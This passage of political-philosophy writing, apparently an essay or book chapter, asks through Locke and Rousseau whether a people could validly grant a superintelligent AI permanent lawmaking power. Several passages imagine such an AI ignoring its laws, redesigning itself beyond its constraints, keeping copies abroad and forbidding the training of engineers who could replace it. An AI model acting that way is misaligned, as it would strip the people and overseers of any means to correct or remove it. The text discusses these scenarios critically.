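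Olsthoorn argues that this makes giving a ruler arbitrary power impossible as well as wrong, and illustrates the difference with a painting by Cézanne. An owner might have a duty not to wreck it because it is too fine to lose. Or he might have bought it on condition that he preserve it, and so never acquired a right to wreck it. On Olsthoorn's reading, people hold their lives in the second way. They own their persons, meaning that they may choose which employer or government to obey, but they cannot give a master the right to kill them at will, because they never had that right. A vote to give a ruler such power is therefore void.

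Many readers now do not believe that God owns them, and some doubt that Locke's conclusion would follow even if he did. A guide to Locke from Essential Scholars (2022) treats the workmanship argument as one of his weaker ones and denies that it establishes the rights he wanted. Nozick kept much of Locke's theory of rights without this premise. Wolfe's *Unalienable* (2018) quotes Nozick as saying that, for Locke, a person's permission cannot justify killing him, because nobody has a right to commit suicide. Nozick himself holds that a person may permit another to do anything to him, unless he owes it to a third party not to allow it. This view readily supports the slavery contract that Nozick was willing to allow.

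Interpreters disagree about how much of Locke's political philosophy depends on his theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, John Dunn thinks so many of Locke's arguments depend on religious assumptions that they have only limited relevance today. A. John Simmons finds secular arguments alongside the religious ones, including hints of the idea that people should not treat their equals as mere means. Jeremy Waldron explores the possibility that Locke's theology supports equality better than modern secular theories do.

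At least two parts of the argument against arbitrary rule need no theology. One is the claim, in the second premise, that no one has a right to dispose of another person's life. An atheist can accept this, and so can Nozick. A majority that votes for an arbitrary ruler therefore cannot hand over the people who voted no. The majority may reply that everyone who joins a political society agrees to accept its decisions, but it would have to show that this agreement included being given a master. The other part concerns children, whom even a unanimous vote would leave out. Locke holds in §118 that a child who comes of age is free to choose which government to live under, so a superintelligence would need the consent of each new generation.

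The other part of the argument is about intention. In §137 Locke says that nobody could suppose people meant to give a ruler arbitrary power, even "had they a power so to do". A man is worse off facing one commander of 100,000 men than facing 100,000 men who each act alone, because the commander has all their force and nobody can be sure that his will is any better than theirs. People who disarm themselves and arm such a ruler are in more danger than they were without a government. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a people tacitly consented to a despot, but a poor one to voters who have read the terms and say they do mean to give this ruler arbitrary power, because they think its will is better.

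### Inalienable rights, or powers nobody had

Scholars also disagree about whether Locke believed in inalienable rights. Wolfe notes that the word "unalienable" does not appear in the *Two Treatises*, though he thinks the idea does. He reports that Willmoore Kendall thought all rights in Locke's system could ultimately pass to the legislative, a view that most commentators reject. Simmons, in *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Treatises* (1983), takes the limits on consent to concern powers that people never had. A person must have a right before it can be inalienable, and on Locke's view nobody has a right to destroy himself.

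A year later Glenn, in *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Argument for Limited Government*, defended the opposite reading. He finds Locke's teaching on inalienable rights in the absolute ban on suicide. The ban limits what a person may consent to, and Glenn thinks Locke's arguments against slavery and for limited government depend on it.

Simmons's reading fits §23 and §135 better, since in both Locke says that a man cannot give a power he lacks. But in §149 Locke says that people never lose their right to keep "what they have not a Power to part with", which sounds very much like an inalienable right. Both readings lead to the same conclusion about the referendum, and they share a weakness, because both depend on Locke's ban on suicide. Several countries now permit assisted dying, and anyone who approves of their laws presumably thinks that people have some power to end their own lives.

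Even if people have the power to end their own lives, it does not follow that they can give that power to a ruler. Locke's maxim that nobody can give what he lacks leaves open whether people can give away everything they have. A citizen, for example, has a vote but cannot sell it to her neighbour. A patient who has asked a doctor to help her die can withdraw her consent until the last moment, but someone who has given a ruler an irrevocable right to kill her cannot. Rejecting Locke's theology removes his proof that such a grant is void, but its supporters would still have to show that it is valid.

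Ellerman argues, without appealing to God, that a person cannot hand over his capacity to decide and to be responsible for what he does, as he can a shovel. If an employee helps his employer commit a crime, the law holds both of them guilty, however obedient the employee was. A contract that treats a person as someone else's tool therefore rests on a fiction, even if he signed it freely. This is a strong argument against slavery, but Ellerman accepts that it also condemns ordinary employment, which will put off many people who would like to use it. Its implications for government are less clear, because a citizen can keep her own judgment and still owe obedience to a law she thinks foolish.

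### Drudgery and the mild ruler

Ellerman criticizes Locke himself over §24, where Locke concedes that men among the Jews and other nations did sell themselves, but "only to drudgery, not to slavery". The master could not kill such a servant at will and had to free him at a certain time, or at once if he destroyed the servant's eye or tooth. Ellerman thinks Locke has banned only the harshest contract, in which the master may kill with impunity, and given the rest a nicer name. Blackstone, who also rejected slavery in that sense, saw nothing wrong with service for life, which he compared to an apprentice's seven years. Locke does mention a date of release, so §24 does not show that he accepted lifelong drudgery. But he does not say the contract would be void without one, and the chapter of Exodus he cites allows a servant who refuses his freedom to serve for ever.

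With §24 in mind, the machine's supporters could redraft the referendum so that the AI would rule permanently, but only by published laws and for the public good. It could not kill or maim anyone at will, it would need an elected assembly's consent to tax, and independent courts could strike down any order that broke these rules. Locke's argument that people cannot give away power they do not have would not void this grant. The AI's power would be limited, like the master's in §24, and §132 allows a hereditary king to hold lawmaking power with no end date.

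The argument applies less clearly to an AI that may do anything except kill. The ban on suicide covers only the power over life, and Locke extends it to liberty by saying that freedom from arbitrary power is closely joined to a man's preservation. In §§17–18 he argues that a man who would take away my freedom must be presumed to want everything else, including my life. That presumption is reasonable for a highwayman. If engineers could guarantee that a machine would never kill, the presumption would fail and the argument from suicide would no longer apply.

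Locke has another reply that does not depend on any danger of death. *John Locke's Republicanism* (Layman 2014) argues that for Locke freedom is the absence of arbitrary power, not something which that absence helps to produce. On this reading, a servant is unfree if his master could mistreat him at will, even if the master never does. In §93 Locke compares an absolute monarch's subjects to working animals, whose owner keeps them from hurting one another because he profits from them. A superintelligence might want no profit from its subjects, so the comparison would be unfair to it. But its subjects would have less protection than the servant in Exodus, whose master was under a law he had not made, and who could claim his freedom under that law if his master knocked out his tooth. In the original referendum, the machine may replace any law, including one that protects its subjects, so they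 could rely only on its good intentions.

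## Locke on trust and resistance: who judges a ruler that cannot be removed

Suppose the voters adopt the milder terms, under which a superintelligence makes their laws permanently, within published rules and for the public good. Forty years later it begins to ignore the rules. Locke would say that the people may take their power back, because they gave it only on trust. In §149 he writes that the purpose of a trust limits the power given under it, and that when the holder plainly neglects or opposes that purpose, the power returns to those who gave it. The community therefore "perpetually retains a Supream Power" of saving itself, even from its own legislators.

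According to §§221–222, legislators betray the trust when they try to seize the people's property or to give themselves or anyone else absolute power over the people. Their motive makes no difference. Locke lists "Ambition, Fear, Folly or Corruption", so a parliament that gives a ruler absolute power out of fear forfeits its own power just as a bribed one does. A chief executive betrays the trust by bribing representatives or by making candidates promise in advance how they will vote, and one who forcibly prevents the legislature from meeting is at war with the people (§155). Locke does not expect ordinary bad government to provoke resistance, because people put up with "many wrong and inconvenient Laws" until a long series of abuses shows them where their rulers are heading (§225).

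### A grant with no end date

In the last paragraph of the *Second Treatise*, §243, Locke seems to take much of this back. He says that if a people gives the legislative power to an assembly and its successors forever, they "have given up their political power to the legislative, and cannot resume it" while that government lasts. The exceptions are if the people set a time limit or the rulers forfeit the power by misconduct.

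The exception for misconduct makes §243 consistent with §149. Suppose a farmer gives a town a field for as long as the town keeps a school there. He cannot reclaim it just because he now wants to graze sheep on it, but he gets it back if the town turns it into a car park. Locke's perpetual grant works the same way. The people cannot end it just because they have changed their minds, as they could if they had only delegated the power. But they have not alienated the power completely, because they recover it if the ruler betrays their trust. A clause barring anyone from ever dismissing the superintelligence, whatever it does, would therefore be void if the superintelligence betrayed that trust.

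Locke's view is less democratic than his reputation suggests. If the machine governed well for forty years, and the people then wanted a parliament again only because they preferred to govern themselves, they would have no right to one under §243. Their children could refuse to live under the machine when they came of age, but under §191 they would have to give up the country's protection and their inherited land.

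### Who shall be judge?

If only a betrayal returns the power to the people, someone has to decide whether a betrayal has happened. In §240 Locke answers, "The people shall be judge". Anyone who appoints a deputy must be able to judge the deputy's work and dismiss him if he fails, and Locke sees no reason why this should change when the welfare of millions is at stake. But in §168 he says that the people cannot be judge in the sense of having a constitutional power to pass sentence on their rulers. No court on earth stands above both the people and their rulers. The people still keep the right to judge for themselves whether they have good cause to resist. Locke says they "cannot part with" this judgment, for the same reason that they cannot grant arbitrary power: they would be giving someone else the liberty to destroy them.

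In §242 Locke suggests a peaceful solution. Where the law is silent or doubtful, the ruler should let the body of the people settle the dispute, since they gave him the trust and know how far they meant it to extend. If he refuses, they can only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke means resist by force. He takes the phrase from the story of Jephthah, the Israelite commander in the Book of Judges who called on God to judge between Israel and the Ammonites and then went to war. Locke had a current political conflict in mind. Essential Scholars dates most of the *Two Treatises* to the early 1680s, when his patron, Lord Shaftesbury, was trying to check the power of Charles II.

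Locke assumes that people can tell when a ruler has turned against them. In §210 he imagines a ship whose captain keeps returning to the course for Algiers, where corsairs sold their captives as slaves, even though winds and leaks often force him off it. His passengers will work out where they are going. Locke also thinks that a ruler who means well can no more hide it than a father can hide his love for his children (§209). This is optimistic, since even a father's love can go unnoticed. A superintelligence could give a plausible reason for each of its decisions, and the people it ruled might be unable to assess those reasons. They might also mistake an honest policy for a betrayal because they did not understand it.

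Subjects of an absolute ruler also have no judge for everyday disputes with him, so Locke places them in the state of nature with respect to him (§90). They are worse off than people with no government, who may at least judge their own rights and defend them as well as they can (§91). Locke says that people who accept such a ruler guard themselves against polecats and foxes but "think it Safety, to be devoured by Lions" (§93).

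Citizens of a parliamentary state have a common judge in most disputes, even though Locke admits in §168 that no earthly judge stands between a legislature and its people. A woman whose house the tax office has wrongly seized can sue, and the tax office will normally obey the court. The argument therefore need not imply that these citizens are in the state of nature. Under the machine in the original referendum, the court's decision would stand only if the machine let it. An AI that made laws but obeyed independent courts would give its subjects a common judge in nearly every dispute, unless it decided to stop obeying the courts.

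### Whether an AI ruler is a foreign power

Locke says that a government dissolves when its prince or legislature delivers the people to a foreign power (§217), because this ends the whole, free and independent society, living under its own laws, that they joined together to preserve. In the passage from Barclay that Locke quotes in §238, a king who does this loses his crown even if he meant his people no harm. A superintelligence might count as a foreign power.

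A machine ruler might count as foreign because it is not a member of the society and a company in another country might own it. But the country's own engineers might have built it, and it need not serve any other nation. The answer matters little, because Locke adds in §239 that the foreignness "signifies nothing". The people are injured by losing their liberty, whoever their new master is. In §217 Locke condemns princes and legislatures, but he does not address a people that chooses a ruler for itself. He already bars a legislature, in §141, from passing on its power to make laws.

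The word "independent" in §217 would matter if one AI ruled several countries. The AI might close one country's mines to benefit another's farmers, and then neither country would be an independent society living under its own laws. Voters who approved that arrangement would be merging their society with others, which is a bigger step than changing their government.

### A right of resistance that cannot succeed

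People who appeal to heaven can lose, and against a superintelligence they might have no chance of winning. Locke says that people in the state of nature at least defend their rights "upon equal terms of force", and he compares 100,000 men who each act alone with one man who commands 100,000 (§137). The commander has destroyed that equality, but he still depends on his soldiers, who have families among the people and may refuse to fire. James II lost his throne in 1688 partly because officers of his own army deserted to William of Orange. A superintelligence with an army of machines would not depend on soldiers who could desert.

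Locke also argues that an oppressed people seldom has to wait long for a chance to throw off its ruler, because the "change, weakness, and accidents of humane affairs" will provide one (§224). Kings fall ill, run out of money and leave their thrones to children. A machine might malfunction, but it need not grow old, and it could keep copies of itself in a dozen countries. Locke calls the right of resistance "the best fence against Rebellion" (§226) because the threat of resistance discourages rulers from provoking their subjects, but it would not deter a ruler that cannot lose.

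*Locke's Theory of Revolutionary Action* disputes the common assumption that Locke failed to consider how revolution would work in practice, and asks whether he believed that the majority always prevails in a just cause. He knew that the weak can lose, and says in §208 that a few oppressed men who fight alone are "sure to perish". He also held that a whole people too weak to resist for the time being keeps the right to do so. If a robber forces a man to sign away his estate and the man cannot get justice, he has "nothing left but patience" (§176), but his son may bring the case when the son is able. A conquered people may likewise renew its appeal until it recovers its rights. Locke's example in §192 is the Greeks, who might justly throw off Turkish rule "whenever they have an opportunity to do it". They rose in 1821, more than a century after he wrote.

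So a right that nobody can yet use still has some value. It means that subjects owe the ruler no obedience and do no wrong if they resist when they get the chance, and that their children have the same claim. But the Greeks won partly because British, French and Russian warships destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet in 1827. People ruled by a superintelligence without rivals might never get such an opportunity, and they could then do little more than judge correctly who is in the wrong.

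### Randolph's objection

The American congressman John Randolph warned in 1803 that a power granted temporarily might be impossible to take back. The United States had just bought Louisiana from France, and a Senate bill gave President Jefferson all the military, civil and judicial powers of the territory's existing officers until Congress provided a government. Wurman reports that Randolph objected, "If we give this power out of our hands, it may be irrevocable", because the president could veto any law that took it back.

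Randolph belonged to Jefferson's party and accepted that the president needed some power to take possession of the territory. According to *Constitutional History of the Louisiana Purchase*, he proposed that the powers should lapse at the end of the session unless Congress acted sooner. Roger Griswold of Connecticut wanted to strike out the whole section, but only thirty members voted to do so. The Act Congress passed that October contains Randolph's time limit and his requirement that the president use the powers to protect the inhabitants' liberty, property and religion.

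That requirement made the grant a trust in Locke's sense, and someone would have had to judge whether Jefferson had kept it. The time limit needed no judge, because the power ended if Congress did nothing, and nobody had to prove that the president had abused it. Rousseau's regular assemblies, which no ruler may cancel, offer a similar protection. But a time limit only works against a ruler who will leave or whom others can force to leave, and the expiry date in Hitler's Enabling Act did not end his rule.

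A power is formally revocable if the law lets the people take it back, and practically revocable if they could actually do so. Denmark's Royal Law was formally irrevocable, yet the Danes replaced it in 1849. A law might let voters dismiss an AI by a simple majority, but if the AI ran the power grid and the hospitals and no human still knew how, voters would hardly dare to dismiss it. Randolph was worried about a veto, which a large enough majority can defeat. Dependence on an AI is worse, because a larger majority would not make it any safer to dismiss the AI.

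### Whether a people may give up the means

Locke's own words support a stronger conclusion than that the right survives. In §220 he says that people who may act only once they have lost their old legislature get "rather Mockery than Relief", because it is like telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty later. They have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. This suggests an argument against appointing an unstoppable ruler in the first place:

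1. No people has the power to deliver its preservation, "or consequently the means of it", to another's arbitrary will (§149).
2. Those means include whatever the people would need to stop a ruler that betrayed them.
3. A people that appoints a ruler it could never stop gives up those means.
4. A ruler that nobody can stop can ignore its own laws whenever it likes, so its power is arbitrary, whatever the constitution says.
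5. So no people can validly appoint such a ruler.

Locke never puts these steps together, though he comes close. Barclay had allowed a people to resist a tyrant only with reverence. Locke makes fun of the idea of striking a king respectfully, and replies, "He therefore who may resist, must be allowed to strike" (§235). In §207 he says a traveller may kill a highwayman who demands a purse with less than a shilling in it, but may not hurt a man who refuses to return £100 left in his care if the traveller can still go to law, because a court can recover the money but cannot bring him back to life. Where the loss would be irreparable and nobody could appeal in time, a person may act before it happens. Giving power to a ruler that nobody can remove looks like that kind of loss.

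The machine's supporters would attack the fourth step. They could say that a machine which always keeps to its published laws does not rule arbitrarily, even if nobody could stop it from breaking them. Layman's reading of Locke, on which a servant is unfree if his master could mistreat him at will, supports the fourth step. The supporters have a better reply if the machine's design makes it unable to break its laws, because then it could not mistreat anyone at will. They would have to show that this was true and would stay true even after the machine redesigned itself. Otherwise the argument voids even the milder grant, since courts and an elected assembly cannot restrain a machine that has become able to ignore them.

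The second step needs a limit, because every state takes some means of force away from its citizens. Tunick (2014) argues in *John Locke and the right to bear arms* that Locke lets a government regulate weapons by properly made laws that serve the public good. People who enter society keep a right to defend themselves, but not by any means they like. Tunick also holds that they need not wait until they are in chains to prepare to fight a tyrant. On this reading, a citizen might have to give up his rifle, but the people as a whole may not give up every means of stopping their rulers.

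A people could therefore let a superintelligence make its laws if they kept soldiers who answered to an elected assembly and engineers who could run the power grid without the machine. Locke doesn't say how much power to resist they would need to keep. They could also lose that power after a valid grant, as the engineers retired and nobody replaced them. Under §243, the people could not take back a permanent grant from a machine that had kept its trust, but they could train new engineers. If the machine forbade that, they would have reason to think it was leading them into slavery, like the captain in Locke's example who steers for Algiers.

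## Rousseau: why a people cannot transfer its will

Locke would let a people give lawmaking to one man and his heirs for good, with a right to take it back only if those rulers betrayed the people's trust. Rousseau thinks a people cannot give lawmaking away at all, even to a ruler who never betrays their trust.

In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau starts from people who can no longer survive separately and have to pool their strength. He asks how they can do this while each still obeys only himself and stays as free as before (I.6). His answer is a pact in which each person gives himself, with all his rights, to the whole community. Everyone gives up the same things, so nobody gains by making the terms harsh. Everyone belongs to the community, so each acquires the same right over the others that he gives them over himself. Together the citizens are the sovereign, and each is also a subject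 who must obey the laws. The general will is the will they have as one body, directed at their common good, and a law is a declaration of that will.

The social pact is itself a total alienation. Rousseau accepts that people give everything away, provided they give it to a body that includes them. This pact must form a people before that people can give itself to a king, and Rousseau complains that Grotius skipped this step (I.5). A vote for a king binds those who voted against him only if everyone had already agreed to accept majority decisions. Without that agreement, a hundred men who want a master have no right to choose one for ten who don't.

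Rousseau has at least six arguments that the citizens cannot transfer their sovereignty to a ruler. He does not separate them, and three appear within a few sentences of one short chapter, *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable* (II.1). Some are meant to show that a transfer is impossible and others that it is void, while one shows only that it is unwise.

### Partial rulers and tomorrow's decisions

The argument from partiality runs:

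1. Only the general will can direct the state towards the common good.
2. A ruler has a particular will, which tends by nature to partiality, while the general will tends to equality.
3. The two may agree on some point, but the agreement cannot last, and nobody could guarantee it.
4. So a people that hands its laws to a ruler has no assurance that he will govern for the common good.

Rousseau calls lasting agreement impossible, but his second premise is a generalization about how rulers behave. On its own, the argument shows that the transfer is unwise, not that it is void.

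This argument would not apply to an impartial ruler, and a superintelligence might be one, since it need not have children to enrich or friends to promote. Rousseau wrote that if a ruler always agreed with the general will, the agreement would be "the effect not of art, but of chance." That was a fair objection to hereditary kings. But if engineers designed an AI to serve the common good and could prove they had succeeded, the agreement would result from design. Rousseau's best reply is that the people would have to keep checking for that agreement, and that the surest check is a power to reject the AI's laws. A people that kept this power would not have alienated its sovereignty. Giving it up would mean trusting the engineers' proof to cover every decision the AI will ever make, so the strength of Rousseau's reply depends on how good the proof is.

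Rousseau's argument from time depends only partly on the ruler's character. The sovereign may say that it now wills what a certain man wills, but it cannot say, "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will". Rousseau gives two reasons. It is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, and no will has to consent to anything that is not for the good of the one who wills. Since sovereignty is the exercise of the general will, a standing promise to adopt someone else's decisions cannot be an act of sovereignty. If self-binding is absurd, the first reason makes such a promise impossible whoever the ruler is. The second makes it void only when the ruler decides something harmful, so it would not apply to a ruler who never did.

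People do consent in advance to decisions they know nothing about. A patient who signs a form before an anaesthetic agrees to whatever the surgeon finds necessary. She does not will each cut, yet the surgeon has a right to make it. Rousseau could answer that she will wake up and can refuse the next operation. He allows something similar in politics, where a ruler's commands may pass for the general will as long as the sovereign is free to oppose them and does not. The people then adopts each decision after it is made, by letting it stand. Under the machine in the original referendum, the people would not be free to oppose anything, so its silence would not count as consent.

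### Whether the people outlives its promise

In the same paragraph of II.1, Rousseau says that a people which promises simply to obey dissolves itself by making the promise. Filled out from I.6 and I.7, the reasoning is:

1. A crowd of individuals becomes a people by uniting to make its laws together.
2. A people that promises simply to obey a master gives this up.
3. So it stops being a people when it makes the promise.
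4. A body that has ceased to exist can neither owe obedience nor confer a right.
5. So the master gets no right to rule.

The fourth step comes from I.7, where Rousseau says that the sovereign owes its existence to the pact and therefore cannot alienate part of itself or submit to another sovereign. Doing so would annihilate it, and "that which is itself nothing can create nothing." A people's promise to obey a ruler is therefore void, however good the ruler, because the promise destroys the body that makes it.

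Denmark is an apparent counterexample, but Rousseau can answer that he means a people in the political sense, a body able to act. The Danes lived under absolute kings for most of two centuries and were still Danes at the end, with the same language and church, but no body of Danes could any longer decide anything for Denmark. Rousseau says in I.5 that a man who enslaved half the world would rule only a collection of individuals, and that his empire would fall apart at his death, like a burnt oak collapsing into ash. He exaggerates the collapse, since Denmark passed quietly from Frederick III to his son.

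A harder objection is that bodies often make valid decisions that end their own existence. When one company merges into another, the successor takes over its leases and debts. In 1707 the Scottish parliament approved a union that abolished it, and the union took effect. A people's last act might likewise be to appoint its master. Rousseau's answer is in I.6, where he says that once the pact is violated, each person regains his original rights and natural liberty. The law keeps a company's leases in force after a merger, but a citizen's duty to obey came from the pact and ends with it, so the new master cannot inherit that duty. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks that political duties come from such a pact, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks they come from something else, such as the benefits of order.

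Rousseau makes a seemingly simpler argument in III.16, where he denies that a people and its rulers make a contract with each other. He calls it "absurd and contradictory for the Sovereign to set a superior over itself". His premises are little more than definitions. The sovereign has the highest authority in the state, a ruler who could override it would be above it, and nothing can be above the highest. He is claiming that a superior to the sovereign is logically impossible, just as nobody in a room can be taller than the tallest person there.

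Taken alone, the argument proves that a people cannot be sovereign and have a master at the same time, but not that a people cannot stop being sovereign. Charles V, for example, gave up his thrones in the 1550s and lived out his retirement in Spain under his son's rule. Rousseau's best reply is that a throne is separate from the king who sits on it, so another king can take it over, whereas sovereignty is the people's own willing and does not exist apart from the people. That reply may well be right, but it depends on his other arguments about the will.

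Even so, the argument from contradiction means that no constitution can keep the people sovereign while letting even a benevolent machine overrule them permanently on every subject.

Rousseau adds in III.16 that nobody could enforce a contract between people and rulers, since the rulers would hold all the force. He compares it to a man giving away all his goods on condition that the recipient return as much as he pleases. Locke had made much the same complaint about absolute kings. Rousseau concludes that rulers cannot hold the people to any terms, because they are the people's officers.

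### Whether a person can promise unlimited obedience

The arguments from dissolution and contradiction concern what a people can do, so they do not apply to Hobbes's covenant, in which separate individuals authorize a ruler and become a people only once they have done so. The citizens of a dissolved state could likewise promise individually to obey the machine. To rule this out, Rousseau has to show that an individual cannot give himself a master, which is the subject of I.4.

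The argument from agency starts from the premise that a person's acts have moral worth only if he is free to will them. Someone who owes another person unlimited obedience has no such freedom, so he has given up being a moral agent. As Rousseau puts it, "to renounce liberty is to renounce being a man". He says this is incompatible with human nature, and therefore impossible, so a contract to do it is void. He also thinks the contract is empty. If the master is entitled to everything the slave has, the slave can hold no right against him, and an agreement under which only one side can have rights is not an agreement.

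Rousseau's argument that a people cannot transfer its will resembles Ellerman's point that an employee who helps his employer commit a crime is still guilty of it. The argument does not depend on how the master behaves. Another argument in I.4 does, because it concerns what a people would gain from the bargain. Rousseau says that a king lives off his subjects instead of feeding them, and that the peace he offers can also be found in dungeons. The Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived peacefully while they waited to be eaten. A superintelligence might feed its subjects and would have no reason to eat them, so they might get a much better bargain than a king's subjects did, but they would still have promised to obey every order.

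However, subjects of an absolute ruler still seem to be moral agents. A shopkeeper in Louis XV's Paris decided for himself whether to cheat his customers, and was to blame if he did. People living under the machine's laws would likewise keep their promises or break them. Rousseau's defender can reply that the shopkeeper remained responsible because he never really owed the king unlimited obedience, though royal lawyers claimed he did. If he had owed it, and an official had ordered him to inform on his neighbour, he would have had no right even to ask whether he should. Under the original referendum, people would owe the machine this kind of obedience, since there would be no limit on what it could command. But the argument has much less force against a machine with permanent authority only over building codes.

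Rousseau also argues that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free. An arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary. Unlike Locke, who makes those who refuse consent give up their inherited land, Rousseau lets each new generation reject the government without leaving. A grant of permanent rule would therefore need renewal every twenty or thirty years.

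### Whether anyone can will on a people's behalf

The argument from representation, in III.15, is the most radical of the six:

1. A law is a declaration of the general will.
2. A will is either one's own or someone else's, with nothing in between.
3. So what a deputy decides is the deputy's will and not the people's.
4. So his decision is not a law unless the people ratifies it.

Rousseau claims that representing a will is impossible, so any law that the people has not ratified in person is void. He infers that the English, who think they are free, are free only while they are electing members of parliament. Mor (2014), in *Law's Author, Things Personated, Political Representation*, calls Rousseau's claim a purely logical deduction from the link between will and sovereignty. Following the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, Mor explains that one person can will instead of another but not for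 him. Even an honest deputy therefore cannot will for the people.

Theorists of absolute monarchy such as Bodin held that a king's counsellors could debate and advise, but that only the king could turn a proposal into law. Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, argues that Rousseau kept this arrangement but put the people in the king's place, so that their deputies may give opinions but only the people can will the law.

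Lawyers would find the second premise odd, because agents make decisions for other people every day. A woman working abroad may give her brother power of attorney to buy her a flat. If he signs for one, she owns it and owes the mortgage. Hobbes based his account of the state on this sort of authorization. Rousseau can accept that she is bound. In II.1 he says that "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will", and her brother has used a power that she gave him and could have withdrawn. But she did not choose that flat. The social pact is meant to leave each citizen obeying only himself, and a citizen bound by somebody else's choice is not doing that.

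Majority voting raises a further problem, because if 60 percent of the citizens pass a law, the other 40 percent must obey a will they voted against. Rustighi (2022) argues in *Paradoxes of Democracy* that the representation Rousseau thought he had excluded returns through majority rule, the lawgiver who drafts a people's first laws, and the executive. Rousseau's defender can reply that the outvoted citizens took part, that their votes counted as much as anyone's, and that they may try again next year, unlike people whose deputies decide without them. But this reply also suggests that the second premise is too stark, since a law I helped to debate and then voted against is neither simply my will nor simply someone else's.

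The argument also implies that nearly every statute now in force is void, because parliaments hardly ever send their laws to the voters. Anyone who uses it against a superintelligence must either condemn parliaments as well or find a relevant difference between the two. Rousseau accepted this implication, and thought that a people could keep exercising its sovereignty only if the city was very small.

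### Principled or practical

Rousseau's objection to representation is easier to accept if he was only giving practical advice, and many of his complaints in III.15 are practical. He says that citizens who have grown rich and lazy pay soldiers to fight for them and deputies to attend meetings for them, and end up with "soldiers to enslave their country and representatives to sell it." His position also varied over his career. Mor notes that in 1755 he wrote that taxes needed the consent of the people "or its representatives". In the early 1770s, advising the Poles on their constitution, he accepted a national assembly of deputies.

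Fralin (1978), in *The Evolution of Rousseau's View of Representative Government*, attributes this to Rousseau's mixed feelings about the political abilities of ordinary citizens, and therefore about representation. Fralin's book *Rousseau and Representation* (1978) argues that Rousseau was less committed to democracy than he appears in *The Social Contract*. According to Urbinati, the book holds that Rousseau turned against representative assemblies in 1754 after studying the institutions of Geneva, his home city, which he took as his model, and not through theoretical reasoning.

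In *Popular Sovereignty but Representative Government*, Marini (1967) finds room for representatives within Rousseau's theory. *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* (2022) sets out a similar view held by Richard Tuck, that Rousseau objected to representatives who were themselves sovereign but not to representative government. On Tuck's reading, the people would vote on fundamental laws, perhaps only once in several decades, and leave less fundamental ones to its agents.

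Douglass (2013) defends the principled reading in *Rousseau's Critique of Representative Sovereignty*. He takes Rousseau to be answering accounts of representation like Hobbes's, in which a crowd becomes a people only when a ruler represents it. On this reading, representative sovereignty violates the sovereignty of the people and the moral equality of citizens, two principles that modern democracies claim to respect. Timponelli, in *Robin Douglass, Rousseau and Hobbes*, a review of Douglass's later book, writes that in Hobbes individuals alienate their wills completely to the sovereign, while Rousseau allows them to transfer power but not will.

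Urbinati explains that representation harms equality by dividing citizens into those who make and obey the laws and those who only obey them. A machine lawmaker would not divide them this way, because none of them would make the laws. Rousseau would not have valued this equality, since he remarks in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) that a despot's subjects are equal because they count for nothing. But the citizens would still be one another's equals, so Douglass's other principle, popular sovereignty, gives the stronger objection to the machine.

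The dispute matters because a practical objection no longer applies once someone solves the problem behind it. If deputies are dangerous because they are idle and take bribes, a lawmaker that is never idle and cannot be bribed avoids that danger, and a superintelligence might be the first such lawmaker. Rousseau himself proposed to remedy corruption in Poland by giving deputies short terms and binding instructions, and by making them account strictly to their constituents afterwards. On a purely practical reading, a superintelligence could be a better remedy than any of these.

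The wording of III.15 favours Douglass. Rousseau says that nobody can represent sovereignty "for the same reason as makes it inalienable", and he then gives the nature of a will as that reason. He brings in laziness and greed to explain how peoples came to have deputies. Poland is harder to reconcile with this reading. Urbinati sees no conflict, because deputies with binding instructions are delegates who carry the voters' decision to the assembly. That holds as long as the instructions cover the question. A deputy instructed to oppose a salt tax would have had to use his own judgment if someone proposed halving it, and his district would have had to obey the resulting law without ratifying it. So Rousseau relaxed the rule of III.15 to some extent for a large country.

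Rousseau did not, however, relax his objection to a master. Polish deputies had to go home and answer for their votes, and the voters could replace them. Fralin and Marini write about representatives of this sort. Even if they are right, the arguments from dissolution and agency still apply to a ruler that everyone must obey and nobody may dismiss.

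## Rousseau on what may be handed over: drafting, administration and emergency rule

Rousseau's ban on transferring sovereignty applies to a people's will but not to its power, which it may transmit to others. He explains the difference in III.1 with the example of a man walking, who must want to go somewhere and have feet that can carry him there. A paralysed man who wants to run stays where he is, and so does a healthy man who doesn't want to. In a state, lawmaking corresponds to the will and the executive to the feet, so the people must make the laws itself but may have others carry them out.

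### Officials on commission

Rousseau leaves officials much of what a modern voter would call politics, because the people's will extends only to making laws. A law must come from the whole people and apply to the whole people, without naming anyone (II.6). It can set up a hereditary monarchy but not choose the king, and it can tax large houses but not decide what a particular owner owes. The government makes all such particular decisions, including declaring war and making peace (II.2), which Bodin had counted among the rights of sovereignty. In carrying out the laws, Rousseau says, the people "both can and should be represented" (III.15).

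Rulers hold their power, Rousseau says, on "simply and solely a commission" (III.1), which the people may limit, change or take back whenever it likes. He calls a contract with rulers contradictory and unenforceable. He also objects that it would concern particular persons and so could not be a law, and the sovereign can act only through laws. Appointments concern particular persons too, so it is hard to see how the people could make them. He answers in III.17 that the people first passes a law creating the office, then briefly turns itself into a government and fills it. He compares this to the House of Commons, which turns itself into a committee to discuss a matter and then reports to itself. Since the people appoints as a government and not as sovereign, no appointment, however solemn, has the standing of a law.

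Locke's perpetual grant binds the people for as long as its rulers honor their trust. For Rousseau, a hereditary monarchy set up by the people is provisional and lasts only "until the people chooses to order it otherwise" (III.18). The people need not show that the king has done anything wrong. Rousseau warns that such changes are dangerous, and that a people should leave its government alone until it becomes incompatible with the public good. But he calls this a maxim of policy and not a rule of right, so even a king whose removal is unwise has no right to keep his office.

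Rousseau allows the government to be a single person. He compares a skilful monarch to Archimedes, sitting quietly on the bank and drawing a great ship afloat (III.6). No other government, he says, gets so much done with so little effort, because no part of it works against another. But for the same reason, nothing restrains the ruler's private interest. Even the best kings, he says, want to be free to be wicked if they please without losing their thrones. He preferred an elected few, and thought it natural for the wisest to govern the many, provided they govern for the people's benefit and not their own (III.5). He expected every government eventually to exceed its commission and try to take the sovereignty for itself (III.10).

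### The drafter who may not enact

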